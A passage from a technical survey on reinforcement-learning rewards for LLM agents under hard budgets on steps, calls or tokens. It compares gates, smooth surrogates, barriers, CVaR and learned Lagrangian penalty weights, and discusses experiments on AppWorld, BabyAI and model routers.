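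The multiplicative sigmoid in the example has a width of 2.5 calls, which is far too wide for the bound to be useful. At $p = 0.5$, the bound is about 0.61, but smoothing raises the objective by only about 0.058, from 0.005 to 0.063.

No such bound holds for additive penalties, because sharpening them doesn't recover the gate. As the additive sigmoid gets steeper, the penalized reward approaches a different hard objective, $S - \mathbf{1}\{C > B\}$, which gives an overspending success 0 but an overspending failure −1. In the example, this objective peaks near $p = 0.12$ instead of 0.19.

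### Sharper surrogates are harder to train on

A steeper decline in credit reduces the error but brings back the noise. The rows of the table differ in how much credit a success loses with each call over the budget. The 33% row is the exponential decay used above.

| Credit lost per extra call | Samples at $p = 0.5$ | Samples at $p = 0.75$ | Best $p$ | Feasible success there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
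| 33% | 24 | 21 | 0.25 | 11.5% |
| 63% | 48 | about 450 | 0.21 | 13.3% |
| 86% | 126 | about 82,000 | 0.19 | 13.5% |
| 100% (hard gate) | 209 | 1.1 million | 0.19 | 13.6% |

A moderate penalty of 63% per call lowers feasible success by 0.3 percentage points compared with the gate, but at $p = 0.75$ it needs over 2,000 times fewer samples. Starting with a gentle penalty and sharpening it as the agent makes fewer calls would avoid most of both the noise and the error. The schedule would need tuning, and the best one depends on how far the agent starts from its budget.

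The gentle penalty also needs few samples because half of all attempts in the example succeed at $p = 0.5$ if cost is ignored, which may not be true of other tasks. If an agent almost never solves the task, regardless of cost, multiplicative surrogates give almost no signal either, however gradual they are.

### Penalty and barrier methods

Penalty and barrier methods in optimisation have long had the same trade-off. A penalty method penalises solutions that break a limit, while a barrier method penalises solutions inside the limit as they get close to it. Making either penalty sharper improves accuracy but also makes the curvature of the objective more uneven.

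*IPO* (2019) brought the logarithmic barrier to policy-gradient training by adding $\frac1t\log(d - \bar C)$ to PPO's objective, where $\bar C$ is the policy's expected cost and $d$ is the limit. This term falls to minus infinity as the expected cost approaches the limit. A larger $t$ brings it closer to a strict penalty that is zero inside the limit and infinite outside it. *CSPO* (2026) points out that a larger $t$ also makes gradients steeper near the limit.

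In the twenty-step example, the best $p$ is 0.25 when the limit is 5 calls on average. The barrier objective, $p + \frac1t\log(5 - 20p)$, peaks at $p = 0.25 - 1/t$ with a curvature of $t$. The peak is at 0.20 for $t = 20$ and at 0.23 for $t = 50$. With a quadratic penalty, the objective $p - \frac K2(20p - 5)_+^2$ peaks above the best $p$, at $p = 0.25 + 1/(400K)$, with a curvature of $400K$. In both cases the error times the curvature is one, so making the error ten times smaller makes the curvature ten times larger.

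With several parameters, only the curvature across the limit rises, so the condition number also rises about tenfold.

Noise makes barriers even harder to use. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) shows that the barrier's gradient contains the constraint's gradient divided by the remaining slack, $d - \bar C$, and training has to estimate that slack. At $t = 50$ the slack at the peak is 0.4 calls. With batches of 22 trajectories, the standard error of the average cost is also 0.4, so about one batch in six would appear to break the limit, and the logarithm is undefined for those batches. *Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search* (2019) notes that the gradient grows without bound near the limit, so no single bound on the curvature holds everywhere, and its analysis uses a local bound around each point.

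Training with a barrier also has to start inside the limit. The agent at $p = 0.5$ averages 10 calls, so its barrier objective is undefined. A developer can't apply the barrier to individual trajectories either, because one that overspends would have an undefined return. The methods above therefore limit average spending. At $t = 20$, the agent averages 4 calls but still overspends in 20% of attempts.

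In their car-following simulation, Peng and colleagues tried a quadratic penalty on the shortfall in the probability of staying safe. Policies trained with penalty weights of 12 and 80 both missed the safety target, and training oscillated with the larger weight. Methods that adjust the weight during training are meant to avoid the need to choose a fixed one.

### Conditional value-at-risk

A developer who wants to limit the probability of overspending can use conditional value-at-risk as a cautious substitute. It is the average cost of the most expensive fraction $\delta$ of trajectories, and for a continuous cost it equals

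$$\text{CVaR}_\delta(C) = \min_\nu\Big\{\nu + \frac1\delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C - \nu)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $\nu$ is the cost that only a fraction $\delta$ of trajectories exceed. The average cost of those trajectories is at least $\nu$, so if that average is within the budget, at most a fraction $\delta$ of trajectories overspend. The formula has no jump, and a trajectory that overspends by more contributes more to it.

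This caution can greatly reduce the number of feasible successes. Suppose the agent in the example may exceed its budget in 5% of attempts. A direct limit on that probability allows $p$ up to 0.14, where 12.4% of attempts are feasible successes. Requiring the 5% of attempts with the most calls to average at most five calls lowers the maximum $p$ to about 0.097 and feasible successes to 9.4%. The agent then exceeds its budget in only 1% of attempts, far below the 5% allowed.

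The noise also remains, because only trajectories that cost more than $\nu$ contribute to the penalty, and the formula multiplies their contributions by $1/\delta$. One trajectory in 20 contributes at $\delta = 5\%$, and one in a thousand at 0.1%. As $\delta$ approaches zero, conditional value-at-risk approaches the highest possible cost, and the estimate depends on increasingly rare trajectories.

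### Smoothing only the gradient

Peng and colleagues' method for safe driving smooths the limit when it computes gradients but not when it checks whether the policy is safe. If $z$ is the distance by which the car is inside the safe region, they replace the safe-or-unsafe indicator at each step with

$$\phi(z,\tau) = \frac{1 + b_1\tau}{1 + b_2\tau\,e^{-z/\tau}}$$

and multiply these values over all the steps in a trajectory. To decide how much weight safety should get, they simply count how many of 4,096 simulated trajectories stayed safe.

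The width $\tau$ was 0.001 in the simulation and 0.07 for a real robot that had to avoid a moving obstacle. With $b_1 = 1$, $b_2 = 0.45$ and distances in metres, the curve falls to one half about 8 millimetres past the limit in the simulation. For the robot, it does so about 25 centimetres past the limit, when the required distance was only 90 centimetres. The robot's smooth product can also reach 5.4 over 25 steps, so it would be a poor estimate of a probability. Counting safe trajectories keeps these errors out of the safety check, but they still affect the gradient's direction.

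In the simulation, training reached a 99.9% safety target in about 250 iterations. Peng and colleagues say it was fast because their method differentiates through a model of the car's motion, while a method without one must first learn to predict safety costs. A developer training a language model usually has no equivalent model to differentiate through, but can still use a smooth surrogate only for training and choose between saved versions of the agent by measuring how often each succeeds within the budget.

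## Penalty weights that are learned during training

When the penalty on cost has a fixed weight, the developer has to guess that weight. If it is too low, the agent overspends, and if it is too high, the agent stops attempting tasks it could have solved. Lagrangian methods adjust the weight during training, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise.

### Two alternating updates

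Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, use this approach to train mathematical reasoning models whose answers must stay within a token budget on average. The goal is to maximise $\mathbb{E}[S]$ subject to $\mathbb{E}[C] \le B$. The Lagrangian puts the goal and the limit into one expression, $\mathbb{E}[S] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C]/B - 1)$, and training alternates between two updates:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[S - \lambda\Big(\frac{C}{B} - 1\Big)\Big], \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\Big\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\Big(\frac{\bar C}{B} - 1\Big)\Big\}.$$

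Here $\bar C$ is the average cost in the current batch, and $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. The policy update is an ordinary policy-gradient step using the current penalty weight $\lambda$. If $\bar C$ is 20% over the budget, $\lambda$ rises by $0.2\eta$, and if it is 20% under, $\lambda$ falls by the same amount.

If training settles at a positive $\lambda$, the average cost equals the budget, and $\lambda$ measures how much a larger budget would raise the success rate. In the twenty-step example, the balance point is $p = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, so a 1% larger budget would raise the success rate by about 0.25 percentage points.

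In one test, Liu and colleagues compared a learned penalty weight $\lambda$ with three fixed values, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a budget of 1,000 tokens. The learned weight gave an average accuracy of 47.1% with 1,643 tokens. A fixed weight of 0.05 gave 41.5% with 1,528 tokens, and a weight of 0.01 gave 45.6% with 2,897. A finer search might have found a better fixed value between 0.01 and 0.05. The learned version was also insensitive to its step size $\eta$, with accuracy staying between 47.6% and 48.3% when they varied $\eta$ tenfold with a budget of 1,500 tokens.

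### What a limit on the average allows

If an agent uses none of its budget on half of its attempts and twice the budget on the other half, its average use equals the budget. $\lambda$ therefore doesn't change, even though the agent exceeds the budget half the time. An agent that goes 1% over budget on 99% of attempts and uses nothing on the rest also keeps its average within the budget. Limiting the average does restrict large overruns, since at most half of attempts can use twice the budget or more.

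Liu and colleagues chose an average limit so that hard problems could take more tokens than easy ones. After training with a budget of 2,000 tokens, their model averaged 1,556 tokens on the MATH benchmark but 3,976 on the harder 2024 AIME. An average limit suits a developer who pays for all the answers together, but not a user with a cap on each task.

Attempts at the same task can also vary widely. In a simulated driving task in *Saute RL*, an agent trained with a Lagrangian method had an average safety cost of 16.7 per episode, but the worst tenth of episodes had safety costs of at least 51.

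### Pricing the overspending event

To control how often the agent overspends, training can put the price on the event itself. Lamb and colleagues set a separate limit for each training budget $b$, requiring that the agent overspend in at most a fraction $\delta = 5\%$ of attempts. The return and the price update become

$$R = S - \Lambda_b\,\mathbf{1}\{C > b\}, \qquad \Lambda_b \leftarrow \Lambda_b + \eta\,(\hat p_b - \delta),$$

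where $\hat p_b$ is the share of attempts in the batch that exceeded budget $b$. The price starts at zero and can't go below it. Separate prices prevent the agent from offsetting violations of a tight budget with good behaviour under a generous one. It can still shift violations between tasks. If a tenth of tasks are hard, it could overspend on half of those and on none of the others and still meet the 5% limit.

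The indicator reintroduces the jump at the budget, with height $\Lambda_b$. The score-function estimator can handle this jump, but the penalty weight has little effect on the policy when nearly every attempt overspends. In the twenty-step example at $p = 0.5$, raising $p$ by one percentage point raises the success rate by one point but the overspending rate by only 0.44 points. The penalty weight must therefore exceed 2.25 before training lowers $p$.

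A penalty weight of 2.25 is far above what the agent needs in the end. Holding overspending at 5% requires $p \approx 0.14$ and a weight of about 0.66. If the weight stayed at 2.25, $p$ would fall to about 0.095, and only about 9% of attempts would be feasible successes, compared with 12.4% at the 5% limit.

Lamb and colleagues cap the penalty weight at 1, so that a success that overspends never scores below a failure that stays within the budget. In the example, this cap stops the weight from reaching 2.25, and an agent that starts above $p \approx 0.45$ learns to spend more. As with fixed penalties, the example exaggerates the danger. Lamb and colleagues say that the cap can leave the overspending rate above the target, and that a strict budget still needs a cutoff when the agent is in use.

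### When every attempt overspends

As with a fixed penalty, a learned price on the event drops out of a group-relative update if every attempt in the group overspends. Let $u_i$ be one if attempt $i$ overspends and zero otherwise, and let $\hat p$ be the share of the group that overspends. Lamb and colleagues also study a return with a second penalty, $P_i$, which grows with the size of the overspend. Subtracting the group mean from each part of this return gives

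$$A_i = (S_i - \bar S) \;-\; \Lambda_b\,(u_i - \hat p) \;-\; (P_i - \bar P).$$

If all attempts overspend, every $u_i$ is one and so is $\hat p$, which makes the middle term zero however large $\Lambda_b$ is. Suppose four failed attempts use 6, 8, 12 and 20 calls against a budget of 5, and the penalty for overspending is 100. Without a further penalty on the size of the overspend, each attempt has a return of −100, so the mean is −100 and all four advantages are zero. Only that further penalty can favour the 6-call failure over the 20-call one.

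The size penalty here is the ramp from *DAPO*, so even that signal disappears if every attempt uses at least twice the budget. If no attempt exceeds the budget, both penalties are zero and the group's training signal comes only from success. In mixed groups, the learned penalty separates the attempts within budget from the others by exactly $\Lambda_b$.

At $p = 0.5$ in the example, 85% of groups of eight consist entirely of overspenders and $\hat p_b$ is close to one, so the penalty weight keeps rising even though it hardly affects the policy.

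When an attempt finally stays within the budget, the full accumulated penalty weight affects its advantage at once. If the other seven attempts in a group of eight exceed the budget and the weight is 1, the penalty term alone adds 7/8 to that attempt's advantage, whether or not it solved the task. An attempt that abandons the task after one step therefore gets the same bonus as one that solves it within the budget. Control engineers call a similar problem windup, in which a controller keeps accumulating error while its output has no effect and then overreacts.

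GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the penalty weight $\Lambda_b$ out of the advantages. In a group of failures where some attempts stay within the budget, those attempts have a return of 0 and the rest have a return of $-\Lambda_b$, so the standard deviation is proportional to $\Lambda_b$. If only one attempt in a group of eight stays within the budget, its advantage is 2.65 for any positive $\Lambda_b$. Lamb and colleagues avoid this by using Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

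### Collapse into cautious failure

Zhang and colleagues expect Lagrangian methods to collapse, with $\lambda$ rising too early and the agent settling on the cheap model. This happens because the training judges an expensive attempt by the agent's current skill. Suppose such an attempt uses one full budget and succeeds 2% of the time early in training, but would succeed 60% of the time after more practice. If success earns a reward of 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.05 per full budget, the penalty is larger than the attempt's expected reward now, but would be much smaller than its expected reward later.

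In principle the collapse corrects itself. Once the agent uses less than its budget, the penalty weight falls towards zero and success becomes worth pursuing again. But if the agent now makes a resource-intensive attempt only once in 1,000 tries, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain one, and recovery may take a very long time.

How fast the penalty weight $\lambda$ falls also depends on the kind of limit. With a limit on average spending, $\lambda$ falls by nearly $\eta$ per update when the agent spends almost nothing. With a limit that lets at most 5% of attempts overspend, $\lambda$ rises by $0.95\eta$ per update when every attempt overspends but falls by only $0.05\eta$ when none does.

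For the larger model of Lamb and colleagues, with 9 billion parameters, $\eta$ is 0.06. Constant overspending would raise the penalty weight from zero to its cap in 18 updates, but perfect compliance would take 333 updates to bring it back to zero, and the whole training run has only 120. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the weight would take 5 updates to reach the cap and 83 to return to zero, in a run of 80. The cap is therefore important for limiting the harm from a high penalty weight, since training is too short to bring the weight back from the cap to zero.

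Zhang and colleagues train each router with a fixed $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.9, so they report no runs with a learned penalty weight. Their closest evidence is a router trained without the usual bonus for solving hard tasks. It saved its budget instead of attempting complex tasks, and its success rate stopped improving early. This supports the claim that a cost penalty can make an agent fail by being too cautious, but not the claim that a rising penalty weight causes this failure.

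*LACONIC* reports a temporary collapse during training with a learned penalty weight. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with the updates above and a budget of 550 tokens. Its accuracy during training fell from 40% to 8%, and its answers shrank to fewer than ten tokens. The model later recovered, and by the end of training it scored 37.2% on four benchmarks with 576 tokens, compared with 37.9% and 747 tokens before training.

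Here the model could already solve many problems and only had to regain a skill, unlike in the case that worries Zhang and colleagues. An agent that has never succeeded might not recover.

Liu and colleagues blame the linear cost, which rewards shortening answers that are already well within the budget. In the policy update, they replace it with a clipped cost, $\max\{C/B - 1,\,0\}$, which is zero up to the budget. With this change, training stayed stable. On a second model with a budget of 1,500 tokens, the clipped cost gave 48.3% accuracy with 2,119 tokens, compared with 47.4% and 3,281 tokens for the linear cost.

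They also capped $\lambda$ so that a wrong answer within the budget wouldn't score above a correct but long one. The cap alone didn't prevent the collapse, since the runs with a linear cost were also capped and still collapsed.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards may have made the collapse worse. If all answers in a group are correct, a linear penalty gives each an advantage that depends only on its relative length, so even a tiny $\lambda$ pushes towards shorter answers as strongly as a large one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.001 with the clipped penalty should also have pushed hard on answers over the budget, yet it hardly reduced their average length.

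Clipping also means that the policy no longer optimises the original problem exactly. Liu and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this lowers the success rate by at most $B/L_{\max}$, where $L_{\max}$ is the longest answer that training allows. With their budget $B$ of 2,000 tokens and maximum of about 4,000, the bound is about 50 percentage points, which is too loose to be informative.

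### Why the price oscillates

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains why costs often swing above and below the limit during training. The penalty weight is a running total of past violations, so it keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit. The weight is then at its highest and the cost is still falling, so the cost drops below the limit. The weight then falls until the cost has climbed back to the limit, and the cycle repeats, with the weight and the cost a quarter of a period out of phase.

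Whether the swings die out depends on the combined curvature of the objective and the limit, which Stooke and colleagues show acts like friction on a spring. Diminishing returns from extra spending, for example, slow the policy as it approaches the balance point.

The twenty-step example has no such friction. At $\lambda = 0.25$ every value of $p$ has the same Lagrangian return, so nothing pushes $p$ back toward 0.25. If training starts at $p = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0$, with exact gradients, tiny steps, and $\eta = 0.14\alpha$, $\lambda$ first climbs to 0.72, nearly three times its balancing value, and $p$ falls to 0.10. After that, $p$ cycles between 0.15 and 0.40 forever. The agent averages exactly five calls over each cycle, but its overspending rate swings between 7% and 87%, so the final agent's rate depends on when training stops.

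Raising $\eta$ tenfold narrows the cycle to between 0.21 and 0.29. Stooke and colleagues found that faster updates to the penalty weight also reduced swings in the constrained quantity for simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. When the updates were very fast, however, the weight jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Proofs that Lagrangian methods converge usually assume that the weight changes more slowly than the policy, but with slow updates the agent can exceed its budget for many rounds before the penalty takes full effect.

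Their remedy comes from industrial control. With $\Delta = \bar C - B$ as the current violation, the price becomes

$$\lambda = \big(K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,(\bar C - \bar C_{\text{prev}})_+\big)_+,$$

where $I$ is the running total of violations, kept at zero or above, and $\bar C_{\text{prev}}$ is the previous average cost. The ordinary method uses only the middle term. The $K_P$ term reacts to the present violation, so it shrinks as soon as the cost starts to fall, which adds the missing friction. The $K_D$ term responds to rising costs before they reach the limit.

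Stooke and colleagues found that adding the $K_P$ term reduced total violations during training in four robot tasks, across a wide range of $K_I$. In the task where they compared rewards closely, the robots kept most of their reward. The method also divides the policy's objective by $1 + \lambda$, so that a large $\lambda$ doesn't enlarge the policy's steps.

*Saute RL*, however, found no significant difference between this method and an ordinary Lagrangian one, even after considerable tuning. On the driving task, the average cost fell from 16.7 to 13.7, but the cost that one episode in a hundred exceeded rose from 64 to 83. Damping steadies the average from one update to the next but doesn't directly reduce the spread between episodes.

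### Solving for the price or doing without it

Training can also compute the penalty weight from scratch at each update. Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* for an agent that answers questions with a cheap model and an expensive one. After each of up to four rounds, the agent accepts one of their answers or continues. Training minimises average cost while keeping reliability above 80% or 90%, which reverses the budget problem. The agent may return several answers, and it counts as reliable if they include the correct one whenever some sequence of choices would have produced it.

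At each step the method solves for the best multiplier within a small trust region, so it keeps no running total that could grow too large. However, the constraint uses an upper bound on reliability, so true reliability may not exceed 90% even when the bound does.

The method therefore relies largely on a separate threshold $\kappa$. The agent follows every action whose probability is at least $\kappa$, and training adjusts $\kappa$ after each question according to whether the answers included the correct one. (The printed update raises $\kappa$ after a miss, which would leave fewer answers, so its sign appears to be wrong.) After training, calibration on separate questions sets the final threshold. Costs were up to 30% lower than with other cost-aware methods at the same reliability. But the method does not cap the cost of a single question, so these results provide little evidence about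 hard budgets.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) uses no penalty weight. Its method learns from recorded data the lowest expected future cost that any policy could achieve after each action. It then allows only actions for which that cost fits within the remaining budget, and maximises reward among them. The estimate of the lowest cost doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so the two can't oscillate in response to each other.

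The guarantee still concerns expected cost, so individual attempts can exceed the budget when outcomes are random. If an agent can stop at any time at no cost, the lowest future cost after an action is zero, and the test reduces to whether the action's cost fits within the remaining budget. Zhang and colleagues apply this test as an action mask after training.

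## Hard and smooth objectives compared in training

If a jump at the budget does little harm to score-function training, agents trained on hard rewards should do about as well as agents trained on smooth ones. Lamb and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, published an experiment in October 2026 that can test this. They trained the same agents with ten budget rewards, only some of which jump at the budget.

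### One pipeline, ten rewards

The agents were Qwen3.5 language models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. In AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, an agent carries out a user's request by repeatedly writing Python code that calls the apps and reading the output. Separate runs limited its steps, app calls or generated tokens. In BabyAI, a text-based grid world with doors and objects, the budget limited turns. The four kinds of budget and two model sizes made eight settings.

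Each agent trained in one environment with one kind of budget. The budget had six possible sizes, and one was drawn at random for each group of eight attempts. Within a setting, runs with different rewards used the same algorithm, prompts, budgets and random seed. The 9-billion-parameter agents trained for 120 updates of 64 attempts each, or 7,680 in total. The smaller agents trained for 80 updates of 256 attempts each.

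To choose the AppWorld budgets, Lamb and colleagues first trained an agent on task success alone and recorded how many steps it used. They set the six budgets at the 1st, 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of those step counts, which gave limits of 10 to 29 steps for the larger model. An agent that ignored its budget and used steps in the same way would stay within the limit on about 42% of attempts overall, but on only 1% under the tightest budget.

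They then counted how often each agent succeeded within its budget. On AppWorld, they used 168 new tasks, with four attempts per task at each budget. A reward's regret is the gap in percentage points between its success rate and the best success rate at the same budget, averaged over budgets and then over the eight settings.

| Reward | Jump at the budget? | Mean regret | Best at a budget | Within 2 points of the best |
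|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned price plus ramp | Yes | 2.92 | 10.8% | 38.8% |
| Gate | Yes | 3.33 | 12.4% | 39.8% |
| Linear cost | No | 3.75 | 11.6% | 39.3% |
| Sigmoid past the budget | No | 3.82 | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Additive sigmoid | No | 4.31 | 14.0% | 39.2% |
| Exponential decay | No | 4.32 | 7.8% | 22.9% |
| Return of −1 for overspending | Yes | 6.00 | 16.1% | 26.0% |
| Learned price alone | Yes | 7.46 | 3.1% | 26.0% |
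| Truncation | Stops at the budget | 7.56 | 6.6% | 20.5% |
| DAPO's ramp | No | 14.01 | 3.1% | 6.5% |

The reward with the lowest regret, which Lamb and colleagues call Dual, combines DAPO's ramp with a learned penalty for exceeding the budget. Each part can subtract at most one half from the reward.

### Did the jump hurt?

The top two rewards both jump at the budget, while the worst is continuous. Some pairs of rewards differ in only one respect, so they give a more precise test.

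The gate and exponential decay differ only on successes that exceed the budget. The gate gives these no credit, while exponential decay gives them less credit the further they go over. Regret was 3.33 points with the gate and 4.32 with exponential decay, so smoothing the jump at the budget limit brought no visible benefit.

Adding a jump to the ramp helped a great deal. Dual uses the same ramp, and its learned penalty on overspending cut regret from 14.01 points to 2.92.

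The ramp's poor result doesn't show that smooth rewards do badly in general, because linear cost is also smooth and its regret was only 3.75 points. Both rewards fall at the same rate between one and two times the budget and are flat beyond that. They differ only in that linear cost also penalizes spending within the budget. The ramp probably did worse because it gives the agent no incentive to leave a margin. With a budget of 20 steps, a success that takes 21 loses only 0.025 of its reward in training but counts as a failure in the test. Linear cost still rewards spending less within the budget, so fewer attempts end slightly over it.

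These results weaken the claim that a discontinuous return makes training unstable. They are consistent with *DLER*, where a hard cutoff on answer length was competitive with more complex penalties.

The experiment also includes a rough version of Zhang and colleagues' recommendation to train on a soft objective and enforce the limit afterwards. The soft objective is linear cost, with its penalty rate tied to the stated budget, and the test enforces the limit by giving no credit for work beyond it. Training on linear cost did about as well as training on the gate.

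### What the agents learned

Before this training, the larger model solved only 37% of AppWorld tasks within 36 steps and the smaller one 19%, even though both could see how many steps remained. Training on success alone helped, but the agent then used about the same number of steps whatever its budget.

Agents trained with most of the budget rewards used more steps and tokens when their budgets were larger, especially on hard tasks. They also saved steps by making more app calls in each one. With a budget of 10 steps, the larger agents trained on the gate, the sigmoid past the budget or Dual made about 1.9 app calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The agent trained on success alone made about one call per step. App calls were harder to reduce, and their number depended more on the task than on the budget.

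The rewards rank differently on compliance, the share of attempts that end within the budget when nothing stops the agent. Giving a return of −1 for overspending generally produced the highest compliance, but no reward produced perfect compliance at every budget. When agents trained on the gate or the −1 penalty overspent, they usually exceeded the budget by comparatively little, although neither reward depends on the size of the overspend.

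The stronger rewards kept their advantage at budget sizes the AppWorld agents had not trained on. They also kept it on 417 harder AppWorld tasks and, without retraining, on 3,116 personal-assistant scenarios from another benchmark, ASTRA.

### Letting attempts run past the limit

The gate also beat truncation on all three measures in the table. One likely reason is that, under truncation, the update omits the action that breaks the budget. If so, the gap should appear with call and token budgets but not with step budgets, and the pooled figures don't separate these cases. Reusing data could also contribute, because the larger model trained on each batch twice.

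Lamb and colleagues gave both methods the same number of updates. Truncation uses less compute because it stops early, so part of the gap might close if the saved compute were used for more training.

### How firm the ranking is

Most of these comparisons use one training run per reward and setting. Lamb and colleagues trained with two more seeds for both the ramp and the sigmoid past the budget, on AppWorld with step budgets and the larger model. At intermediate budgets, the three ramp runs differed by around ten percentage points and the three sigmoid runs by a few. The sigmoid generally stayed ahead, including after 200 updates instead of 120, but the ramp could overtake it at the loosest budgets.

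Noise also inflates regret, because regret compares each reward with whichever one happened to do best. If ten rewards were equally good and each measured success rate had independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, each reward would have an average regret of about 3.1 points. Dual and the gate have regrets close to this, so the data can't distinguish between the first six rewards in the table. The ramp's regret is too large for noise of this size to explain.

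The training pipeline may also have favoured the gate. Before each update, it dropped groups whose advantages were all zero. It then randomly discarded attempts, or parts of attempts, with negative advantages until these made up at most a quarter of the batch. When returns are zero or one, successes and failures push the policy in the same average direction, so discarding some failures changes only the size of the step on each task.

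With graded returns, the same filter can change the direction of the update. In the twenty-step example at $p = 0.5$, with the mean return as baseline, successes under the ramp push $p$ up by 0.023 and failures push it down by 0.018, for a total of +0.005. Discarding two thirds of the failures, so that they make up a quarter of the batch, raises the total to +0.017, which more than triples the ramp's push towards overspending. The filter may also have hurt the ramp in the real experiment, although a successful attempt there gains less from extra spending than in the example.

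Feasible successes were also fairly common, at least under the looser budgets, and an agent could apply what it learned there to the tight ones, so the experiment tests the effect of the jump much better than the effect of scarce successes. If only one attempt in 200 had succeeded within its budget, as in the example at $p = 0.5$, the larger model would have had about 38 successes in its whole training run.

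Lamb and colleagues don't report gradient variance, so their results don't directly test the claim that gradients are noisier under a hard objective. A developer could measure the noise by splitting a batch into two independent halves and computing gradient estimates $\hat g_1$ and $\hat g_2$ from them. On average, $\hat g_1 \cdot \hat g_2$ equals the squared length of the true gradient, and $\frac12\|\hat g_1 - \hat g_2\|^2$ equals the variance of one half-batch estimate. Dividing the second average by the first gives the relative variance. A fair comparison would compute it for every reward at the same policy, because training with different rewards produces different policies.

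### Enforcing the limit only in use

Zhang and colleagues trained a router with 1.5 billion parameters. To prepare for training, they ran each task five times with the cheap model alone and five times with the expensive one. They classed a task as easy if the cheap model solved it at least four times, hard if only the expensive model could solve it reliably or at all, and intractable if the expensive model always failed.

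For each hard task, the demonstration was the cheapest success from 20 attempts that used the expensive model with a probability rising from 5% to 100%. For the other tasks, it was an attempt by the cheap model alone. The router learned to imitate these demonstrations before reinforcement learning began. Its reward was then 1 for a success, plus 0.5 if the task was hard, minus a penalty of up to $\lambda$ for cost.

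Training on the smooth objective still required the demonstrations and the hard-task bonus. Without them, ordinary reinforcement learning on success minus cost did about as well as a random router on ALFWorld and AppWorld. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of successes, which a soft penalty doesn't fix.

They then limited the number of expensive calls and switched to the cheap model once these ran out. The table shows their results averaged over ALFWorld, AppWorld and SciWorld, a set of simulated science experiments scored on partial progress.

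| Router | 5 calls | 10 calls | 15 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive model first, until the calls run out | 51.2 | 54.6 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5, told how many calls remain | 51.9 | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 54.3 | 57.2 | 58.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method, low price | 50.8 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method, high price | 56.3 | 58.8 | 58.3 |

The cheap model alone scores 45.5 on average. The expensive model alone scores 65.2, but makes between 19 and 25 calls per task.

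On AppWorld with 10 calls, the two trained routers scored 65.0% and 64.8%, almost the same as the 64.9% from the simple rule of using the expensive calls first. Zhang and colleagues infer from the rule's strong result that early steps matter most, because an early mistake can spoil the rest of the task.

A softly trained router can therefore work under a hard limit, but the experiment didn't include a hard-trained router, so it can't show which kind of training is better.

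### Why one price doesn't fit every limit

The high-price router makes about 7 to 9 expensive calls per task on average, whether the limit is 10 or 15, so it gains almost nothing from the higher limit. The low-price router makes more than 13 calls when the limit is 15, but when the limit is 5, it uses nearly all of them without being selective enough.

With a fixed penalty per expensive call, the router learns to make the call whenever the expected gain in success exceeds the penalty. Under a hard limit, the right threshold is the expected gain from the least useful call that the limit still allows, so it rises as calls become scarcer.

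Suppose an expensive call at each of 20 steps would raise the chance of success by 0 to 5 percentage points, with every value in that range equally likely. The router receives this value before choosing whether to make the call. The table gives the total gain in percentage points.

| Threshold for an expensive call | Limit of 5 calls | Limit of 15 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 points | 19.9 | 28.9 |
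| 1.25 points | 15.6 | 44.5 |
| Perfect hindsight | 21.4 | 46.4 |

The stricter router does better with a limit of 5 calls and much worse with a limit of 15, the same reversal as in the experiments. At either limit, routing with hindsight scores less than 2 points higher than the better threshold. In this example, most of the loss comes from using a threshold meant for a different limit, and relatively little comes from failing to adjust the threshold during the task.

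A developer who knows the limit in advance can train a router with several different penalties on resource use and keep the version that performs best within the limit. If limits vary, the policy needs the limit as an input during training, as in the experiment by Lamb and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues list this as future work.

### Planning ahead instead of training

Liu and colleagues leave the agent's training unchanged and check each tool call before the agent makes it. A second language model simulates the rest of the task as if every tool call succeeded, which reveals the agent's current plan. Their planner then divides each call's price by its estimated chance of working, because agents tend to retry until a call succeeds. A 4-cent call with a 50% chance counts as 8 cents.

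The planner blocks a call if either the call's cost or the plan's estimated cost, multiplied by a caution factor, exceeds the remaining budget. The agent then receives the simulated steps that led to the problem and chooses again. Liu and colleagues report that this method keeps every task within its budget and solves substantially more tasks than their baselines.

This approach can use new prices immediately. Lamb and colleagues don't test this, because a step or token always uses the same amount of the budget in their experiments, and they leave monetary budgets to future work. The planner's accuracy depends on the simulation, however, so a tool that fails more often than predicted can still use up the budget before the agent finishes.

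### What developers use

Developers of large models have used both kinds of reward. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning at several levels of reasoning effort. According to Lamb and colleagues, its developers trained a separate expert for each effort level with a step-shaped reward, then trained a single model to imitate the experts. Because each expert learned only one effort level, this method avoids having to fit one penalty rate to every limit.

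DeepSeek chose a linear penalty. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the prompt states an effort level $b$ between 1 and 100, and an attempt with $\ell$ reasoning tokens loses

$$\min\Big\{C_{\max},\; k_0\,e^{-(b - b_{\min})/\tau}\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\Big\}.$$

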